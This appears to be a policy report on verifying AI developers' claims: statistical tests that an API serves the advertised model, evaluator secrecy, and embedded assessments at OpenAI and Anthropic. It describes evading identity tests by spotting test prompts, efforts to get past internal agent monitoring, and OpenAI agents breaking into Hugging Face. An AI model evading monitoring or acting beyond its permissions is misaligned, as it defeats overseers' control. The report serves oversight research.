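Suppose the trusted copy and the service are each asked to name a colour in one word. The copy outputs "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the service returns each half the time. Two answers from the copy match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), two from the service match 50% of the time, and one from each also match 50% of the time. The measure adds the first two rates and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the copy and the service had the same odds, it would be zero on average. To check whether chance could explain the result, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and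 counts how often a value this large appears.

With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test typically detected a compressed or otherwise altered model 77% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, while false alarms would explain only one or two. The differences don't prove dishonesty, but some services' answers were further from the real model's than a different model's would have been.

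The test needs trustworthy answers to compare with, and outsiders can't generate them for a closed model because they have no copy of it. An evaluator that tested a model before release could instead use the answers it collected then to check whether the public product is the same version, with a known rate of false alarms. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest using earlier answers from the same service to check whether a model has changed.

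A dishonest company can try to evade the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a company could recognise test questions and send them to the real model, or mix the real model's answers with those of a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test whose prompts look like ordinary traffic, but the tester needs full access to a reference model.

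Honest companies also run the same model in slightly different ways, which a very sensitive test could mistake for cheating. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to allow for these differences. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 honest services it was tried on. With a few hundred requests, it could detect a company that substituted another model in 10% of its answers.

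A pass is still weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Retraining a model tends to leave traces even in its answers on unrelated topics. Gao and colleagues could often detect a model retrained on computer code from the way it continued Wikipedia articles. But a company that sent only biology questions to another model would leave no trace in those continuations.

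| Method | Cost | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 72 times ordinary GPU time (FlashProve) | The checking program, and that the whole-number version behaves like the real one |
| Hardware attestation | About 48 times the GPU price in a 2025 prototype | The chip maker |
| Statistical identity test | Less than $1 per service in 2024 | The source of the reference answers, and that the company did not spot the test |

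### Secrets on both sides

Developers want to protect their weights, and evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that most proposals for secure evaluation overlook the evaluators' secrets. They define a privacy problem as an overlap between what one side needs to know and what the other wants to hide. When each side needs to know something the other wants to hide, the problem is one of mutual privacy.

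Evaluators need to keep their questions and scoring methods secret, partly because a developer that knows either could tune its model to the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose software recognised official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such clues, because it usually knows about the test already. Secrecy also matters because questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous if they leak.

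Some companies promise not to keep any record of a customer's requests, but evaluators can't normally check this. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the security company Dragos reported privacy failures in November 2026 at several companies that run AI models for others. Some of these failures affected requests that customers had marked as not to be stored. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to such companies, then removed 125 of their services from its list of those eligible for such requests.

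Secure hardware alone is not enough. Miller reports that OpenRouter disconnected three companies because of a test in which someone planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would use them. One of the companies was apparently Phala, which runs models only on secure hardware.

Uncertainty about whether developers log test questions already affects how people test models. When OpenAI's o3 took the ARC-AGI reasoning test, the test's makers used a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues note that South and colleagues' protocol would not have helped, because it lets the developer see the whole audit. Schnabl and colleagues' hardware-based design hides the questions from the developer as well as the weights from the evaluator, a considerable advantage over the zero-knowledge systems built so far.

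Developers have some legitimate reasons to watch evaluators, such as checking that they stay within the agreed limits and don't try to copy the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it when the work is over, so that there is less need for constant monitoring. Watching may also let a developer help the evaluators. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped them find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could provide more access and information instead, and that independence is worth some duplicated work.

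A neutral third party could see both sides' secrets and tell each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the third party.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Arms inspectors face a similar problem when a country offers a nuclear warhead for dismantling. They need to know that the warhead is real, but the country will not let them learn its design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, proposed a solution that uses physical measurements instead of software.

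The inspectors first need a template, a warhead that they have good reason to think is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from missiles in service. They then fire neutrons through the template and the warhead being inspected, and detectors behind both warheads count the neutrons that get through. These counts would normally reveal the design. To prevent this, the host country secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that the expected number of neutrons would bring it to a fixed total.

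Suppose each detector should end at a count of 1,000. If the host expects 300 neutrons to reach one detector and 850 to reach another, it starts them at 700 and 150. A real warhead brings both to about 1,000, so the inspectors see a uniform image. A fake that lets 500 neutrons through to the first detector brings it to about 1,200. The host also adds the right amount of random variation to the starting counts, so that inspectors can't learn anything from the noise.

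A dishonest host could load the detectors to match the fake. To catch this, the inspectors ask for two identical sets of detectors and choose at random which to use on the template and which on the object. If the host has loaded one set for a real warhead and the other for a fake, the random choice exposes the cheating half the time. After ten rounds with new detectors, the host would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection.

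The hidden starting counts work like a cryptographic commitment, because the host has to fix them before it knows how the inspectors will use them. The protocol shows only that two objects match, so the inspectors' belief that the template is a real warhead depends on how they got the template. A proof of a model's identity has the same limit. Even a perfect proof that customers are using the model an evaluator tested wouldn't reveal a dangerous capability the evaluator missed.

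Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested their proposal in computer simulations. Later experiments used metal cubes, not warheads.

### How a weak checker can test a strong party

Outside evaluators can learn something from a developer they don't trust by asking for things that only an honest developer could reliably provide. Computer scientists have studied this idea since the 1980s as "interactive proofs", in which a checker with limited computing power questions a more powerful "prover" who may be lying.

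For example, suppose an expert claims to can tell apart two wines that taste identical to the checker. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose which wine to pour, then asks the expert which it is. An expert who is only guessing has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers are therefore strong evidence that the wines differ, even though the checker still can't taste the difference.

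The same approach can save a great deal of calculation. Suppose a powerful computer claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. The checker could repeat the multiplication, but the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much quicker way in the 1970s. The checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

If *C* is wrong, this test catches the error at least half the time, and 20 tests all miss it less than once in a million times. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns the usual way takes about a trillion steps, while the 20 tests take about 6 billion in total. Most of a language model's computation consists of such multiplications, which is one reason checking a proof of its answer can take so much less computation than producing the answer.

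Checking can also require less data. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff consider a prover that offers a rule learned from data, such as a way to sort inputs into two groups. The checker must decide whether the rule is nearly as good as the best of its type. It can easily use a modest random sample to estimate how often the rule is wrong. It is harder to rule out a much better rule that the prover missed or concealed.

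They prove that the prover can help with this even if the checker doesn't trust it. For one family of rules, the number of examples needed to learn a good rule grows in proportion to *d*, a standard measure of the family's complexity, but verification takes only about √*d*. If *d* were 10,000, learning would take 10,000 examples and verification 100, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. For another family, they prove that verification needs almost as much data as learning.

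Those results assume that the checker has examples with correct answers. That assumption is reasonable for a model that sorts photographs, but nobody has a list of correct answers for everything a chatbot might be asked to do. The results also measure average error, and a safety evaluator may care most about a failure that is too rare to affect the average.

### Machine-checked proofs and the claim that a model is safe

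Mathematics is the clearest case where people can accept the work of an AI system they neither understand nor trust. The system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, spelling out every step. A much simpler program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker may have a few thousand lines of code, whereas software that searches for proofs can have hundreds of thousands. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether the AI system was reliable or was trying to deceive anyone.

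People still have to read the theorem. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Anthropic's team ran into this problem with FlashProve. They used Lean to prove that a slow version of the checking program accepts only what their theorem covers, and the slow and fast versions agreed on every test. But Pogorelec reports that the team would not promise that the research paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

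FlashProve at least has a definite statement to compare, namely that these weights, given this input, produce this output. "This model scored 4 out of 40 on this test" is equally definite. Even some claims about all possible inputs are precise, such as "this model never outputs this password", although they may be far too hard to prove for a large model.

A mathematical proof that a model is safe would require a definition of harm and a description of every situation in which people might use the model. Even a narrower claim, such as "this model will not help anyone build a biological weapon", depends on what the user already knows, which materials they can get and what they do with the answer. Nobody has turned these facts about the world into a mathematical statement that a program could check. An evaluator could instead prove a precise claim about test scores, but would then need a separate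 argument that those scores show the model is safe.

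## Evaluators working inside the company

Even a score proved correct doesn't show how a developer trained its model, what the model does inside the company before release, or whether anyone there is watching it. To find out, evaluators began working inside developers' offices in 2026. In an embedded assessment, outsiders can access some of a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. They can learn far more than from testing a finished model, but the developer largely decides what they see, whom they talk to and how much of the evidence they can publish.

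### What a finished model can't show

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before its release comes too late, because some of the most serious harm could happen while only the company is using the model. During that time, the model might, for example, start running somewhere without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.

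Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator inside the company can check how much of a model's work the monitoring covers, look at the alerts and ask who read them.

Inside access also helps evaluators assess models that recognise tests. Evaluators can read logs of a model's ordinary work for the company to see what it did when nobody was testing it. They can also use training records to check whether the developer's training penalised the model for writing about cheating, which they can't determine from its written reasoning.

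Charnock and colleagues add some practical advantages. Evaluators on site can follow up a surprising result by asking the engineers who built the system. The most sensitive material can stay in the building, which makes theft less likely than with remote access. If the two sides have agreed the terms in advance, evaluators can also start work quickly after an accident. The drawbacks are that outsiders may come across trade secrets by chance, that helping them takes up employees' time, and that they may find something embarrassing or illegal. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already put up with onsite inspection, but the AI evaluators of 2026 were on site by invitation.

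### From three weeks at Anthropic to four agreements at OpenAI

According to Charnock and colleagues, the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

METR was also running a pilot with four developers at about that time. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Evaluators can therefore test an unreleased model without working in the developer's office. They are more likely to need to work there to examine the systems and people around the model.

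The second embedded assessment took place after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days in July and August. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, so on those points they depended on what OpenAI gave them.

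They also had little time. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 24 eight-hour days to read them, and the three investigators had at most 18 working days between them. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This made the investigation less dependent on OpenAI's account of events, but the investigators had to rely more on tools they could not fully check.

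In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

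By then METR was already studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and it interviewed researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer.

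In October, METR also published the results of a test at OpenAI. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for ways past the company's monitoring of its internal agents, and they too found new vulnerabilities.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** is to send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
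- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
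- **Goodfire**, a company that specialises in interpretability, will study the internals of models during training.

If Apollo's six people work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, roughly eight times as many as the investigation of the break-in and the two monitoring tests took combined.

Unlike the other evaluators' work, Goodfire's is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to OpenAI's announcement, although Goodfire will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as a fourth independent check.

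### Five conditions for a credible assessment

Less than a week after Altman's promise, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least five things:

1. Developers should use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose payment does not depend on the findings. The evaluators should keep full editorial control.
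2. Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Developers should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
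4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and evaluators should be able to count on keeping their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data. This includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and people from METR and Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity. Evaluators have an interest in better terms for their own work, but the conditions are still a useful standard because each addresses a specific way a developer could influence a result.

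The letter also cites AEF-1, a standard from the same forum that defines terms for outside evaluations. METR was an early user, in its pilot with four developers, and Transluce plans to use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If evaluators describe their terms in the same way, readers can compare their assessments. The signatories thought far more work was necessary and wanted such conditions to be increasingly standardised and enforced.

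### What OpenAI's evaluators agreed to

The evaluators have published some of their terms. Those in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo's statement as Mowshowitz quotes it, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Question | Published term | Does the evaluator still depend on OpenAI's word? |
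|---|---|---|
| Who grants further access? | Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides | Yes, about anything that OpenAI declines to show |
| Who approves staff? | OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends | Not for facts, but OpenAI can influence who looks for them |
| Which employees may talk? | Apollo may talk freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others who approach it | Partly, because OpenAI chooses who describes its practices |
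| When must OpenAI confirm what employees say? | Before Apollo publishes it, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Yes, unless Apollo finds its own evidence |
| What may OpenAI redact? | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | No, but readers then depend on Apollo's word |
| What may the evaluator not publish? | Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses | No, but the public doesn't see those results |

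Control over further access probably matters most, because evaluators can't judge the importance of a record they have never seen. Transluce will at least report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would reverse the default, so that evaluators get whatever they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

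OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, since the staff will handle valuable secrets. But a company could use the same power to turn away an unusually critical researcher, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had done so.

The rule about conversations could discourage employees from reporting problems. An employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved can approach Apollo, but Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. That helps when the evaluators know whom to ask for, but less when only the employee knows there is a problem. The letter's condition on retaliation protects evaluators but does not mention the employees who talk to them.

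If an engineer tells Apollo that nobody read a monitoring system's alerts for a month, Apollo can't simply publish this. It can look for independent evidence, such as records of who opened the alerts, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement, which the terms call an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has some advantages, since an engineer can be mistaken and a company can't easily disown a formal statement. But an attestation is also an assurance from the developer, which the assessment was meant to avoid relying on. If Apollo finds the records, the public no longer needs OpenAI's word. If Apollo finds nothing and OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's account, readers learn that there was a disagreement, but perhaps not that it was about a month of unread alerts.

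The letter's signatories wanted redactions to protect only critical interests. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of "intellectual property and other non-public information", which is much broader because most of what an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of Apollo's agreement.

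Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report will cover only released models. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its testers and the released models did not, the report could include only the finding about the released models. Readers therefore cannot infer anything about the internal model from a favourable report, even though risks before release are one of the main reasons to embed evaluators.

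The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This nearly meets the letter's condition about direct contact with boards, and it lets somebody outside OpenAI's management see the full evidence. The public still has to trust the committee to act on it.

### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

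Both tests of monitoring systems found weaknesses that the developers could then fix. The most important result so far, however, is METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each generation of models helps to build a better one, progress could become too fast for anyone outside the company to follow, and outsiders who see only released models would learn of the speedup late.

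METR (2026) had already studied the question from documents in May, when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

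So an evaluator can find errors without working inside the company. But METR could run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and it could see that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research. Such outside evidence is much scarcer for models that a company hasn't released.

In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not have told from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3.

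METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But it also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. METR needed private figures to reach this disagreement, which is the kind an outside evaluation should be able to reveal.

For October, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right. The team said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

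The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8, but this covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't establish that the pace of progress has doubled, and METR's judgement also rested on evidence it could not publish.

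Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability, with no lasting change in pace. Adding the newer, unreleased models to the graph makes that reading much harder to defend. The estimate also rose to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. Greenblatt, one of the investigators at OpenAI, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

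METR then had to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. If the contributions are additive and the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Anthropic's own staff had no agreed view on how much AI contributed.

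### Conclusions without most of the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk and could say where a redaction mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

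Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same, and faster progress is the danger METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

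Redaction doesn't have to go this far. In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except what the report noted. That investigation covered only one incident, though, and probably touched on fewer commercial secrets than a study of how a company does its research.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the full version, tried to reason from what was left. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled pace and asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working:

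1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done. Researchers must then be getting four to nine times as much done (2² to 3²).
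3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today must be higher, perhaps around ten.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are surprisingly close, as Cotra remarks, but this is weak confirmation. Employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Both figures were also published in the same report about the same company, so they aren't separate sources.

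Cotra also compared the findings with Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, but notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continued acceleration to AI are redacted, so even a colleague of the evaluators has to trust them on that step.

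### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics of OpenAI's pilots object first to Altman's own phrase. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and thought it odd to compare someone to an employee if that person could discuss work only with approved colleagues. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

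OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has a point that nobody had settled how such assessments should work, but it could have started from AEF-1, which already existed, and from the standard for access that the letter had set out two months earlier.

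Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He welcomes the pilots, considers the evaluators credible and their investigations valuable, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to host them. But he thinks the pilots clearly fall short of what Altman promised. Both judgements seem right. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which should show whether the first terms were a cautious start or the most that OpenAI would accept.

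The disagreement sharpened within three weeks. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

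They may partly disagree about timing. Apollo's assessment has two stages, and Chen was describing initial access, so OpenAI could still widen it. But OpenAI had promised in its announcement that the first stage alone would include selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. One part of one model's training seems unlikely to cover all of that.

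The narrower scope would leave most of Apollo's questions unanswered. Apollo planned to examine whether training rewards models for undermining controls, whether strong tests can provoke models to do so, whether models have tried it while working inside OpenAI, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. Records from part of one model's training would mainly help answer the first question, and only for that model. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's remit.

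Apollo joined the pilot with reservations. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. But it had secured the right to explain the limits of its work in public. Meinke's complaint didn't get Apollo any more access, but it warned readers months before the final report that a finding of "no subversion" might cover very little.

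## Who chooses, pays and can punish the evaluator

Apollo could warn readers about its narrow access, but OpenAI chose Apollo and can choose someone else next time. A company with that power can get a misleading result even if nobody lies. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and five honest evaluators would each independently miss it 20% of the time. If the company can hire all five and mention only one that found nothing, it has about a 67% chance of getting a favourable report (1 − 0.8⁵). A reader who knows each evaluator's miss rate, but not how the company picked one, would put that chance at 20%.

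An evaluator that reports more problems than its rivals gets less work, so lenient evaluators grow and strict ones may become less strict. Four economists measured the size of this effect in a real market by changing who chose and paid the auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

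*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for new ones:

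1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges that could not compete for these audits re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

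Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings of dust from boiler chimneys were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80% but did not end them, since auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

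Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28%. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator was also most likely to act against these plants. When a plant exceeded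 a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when the excess was under 50%. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A central fund achieves little if plants can still pick lenient auditors, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

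The regulator approved a similar system in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors at random and that plants pay a fixed price, so plants are paying for their audits again but can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. Duflo and colleagues measured only two years, and warn that the benefits could shrink if, for example, the people doing the re-measuring began to collude with auditors.

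### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators face much the same incentive as Gujarat's auditors did under the old rules, because they need developers' goodwill to get access to future models. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor might also fear a lawsuit if an honest report lowered a developer's share price, and so could decline to audit the riskiest systems.

The measurements are harder to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, the colleges used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, at the same spot in the plant, so a large and consistent gap between their readings was strong evidence of false reporting. Two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores because one put more effort into elicitation. If a second team finds an ability that the first missed, the first may have been lenient or may just have had a smaller budget. An accuracy bonus would be risky for the same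 reason. Without a settled way to find the right answer, it would reward evaluators for agreeing with each other, and an evaluator who gave a correct but unusual warning would lose money.

Random checks also work best on people who do many small jobs. If inspectors recheck one reading in five, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI evaluator who softened three large reports would have only a 49% chance. Inspectors could recheck a larger share, but each recheck might take weeks and need the developer's help.

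### Enron and FrontierMath

The best-known failure by an auditor chosen and paid by its client is Arthur Andersen's audit of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid the accounting firm about $52 million, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, even though it had its entire reputation to lose. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and in 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

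The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created an overseer for accounting firms and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audit. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but the act gave this job to a committee of the company's board, where previously managers had often done it. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US financial regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed.

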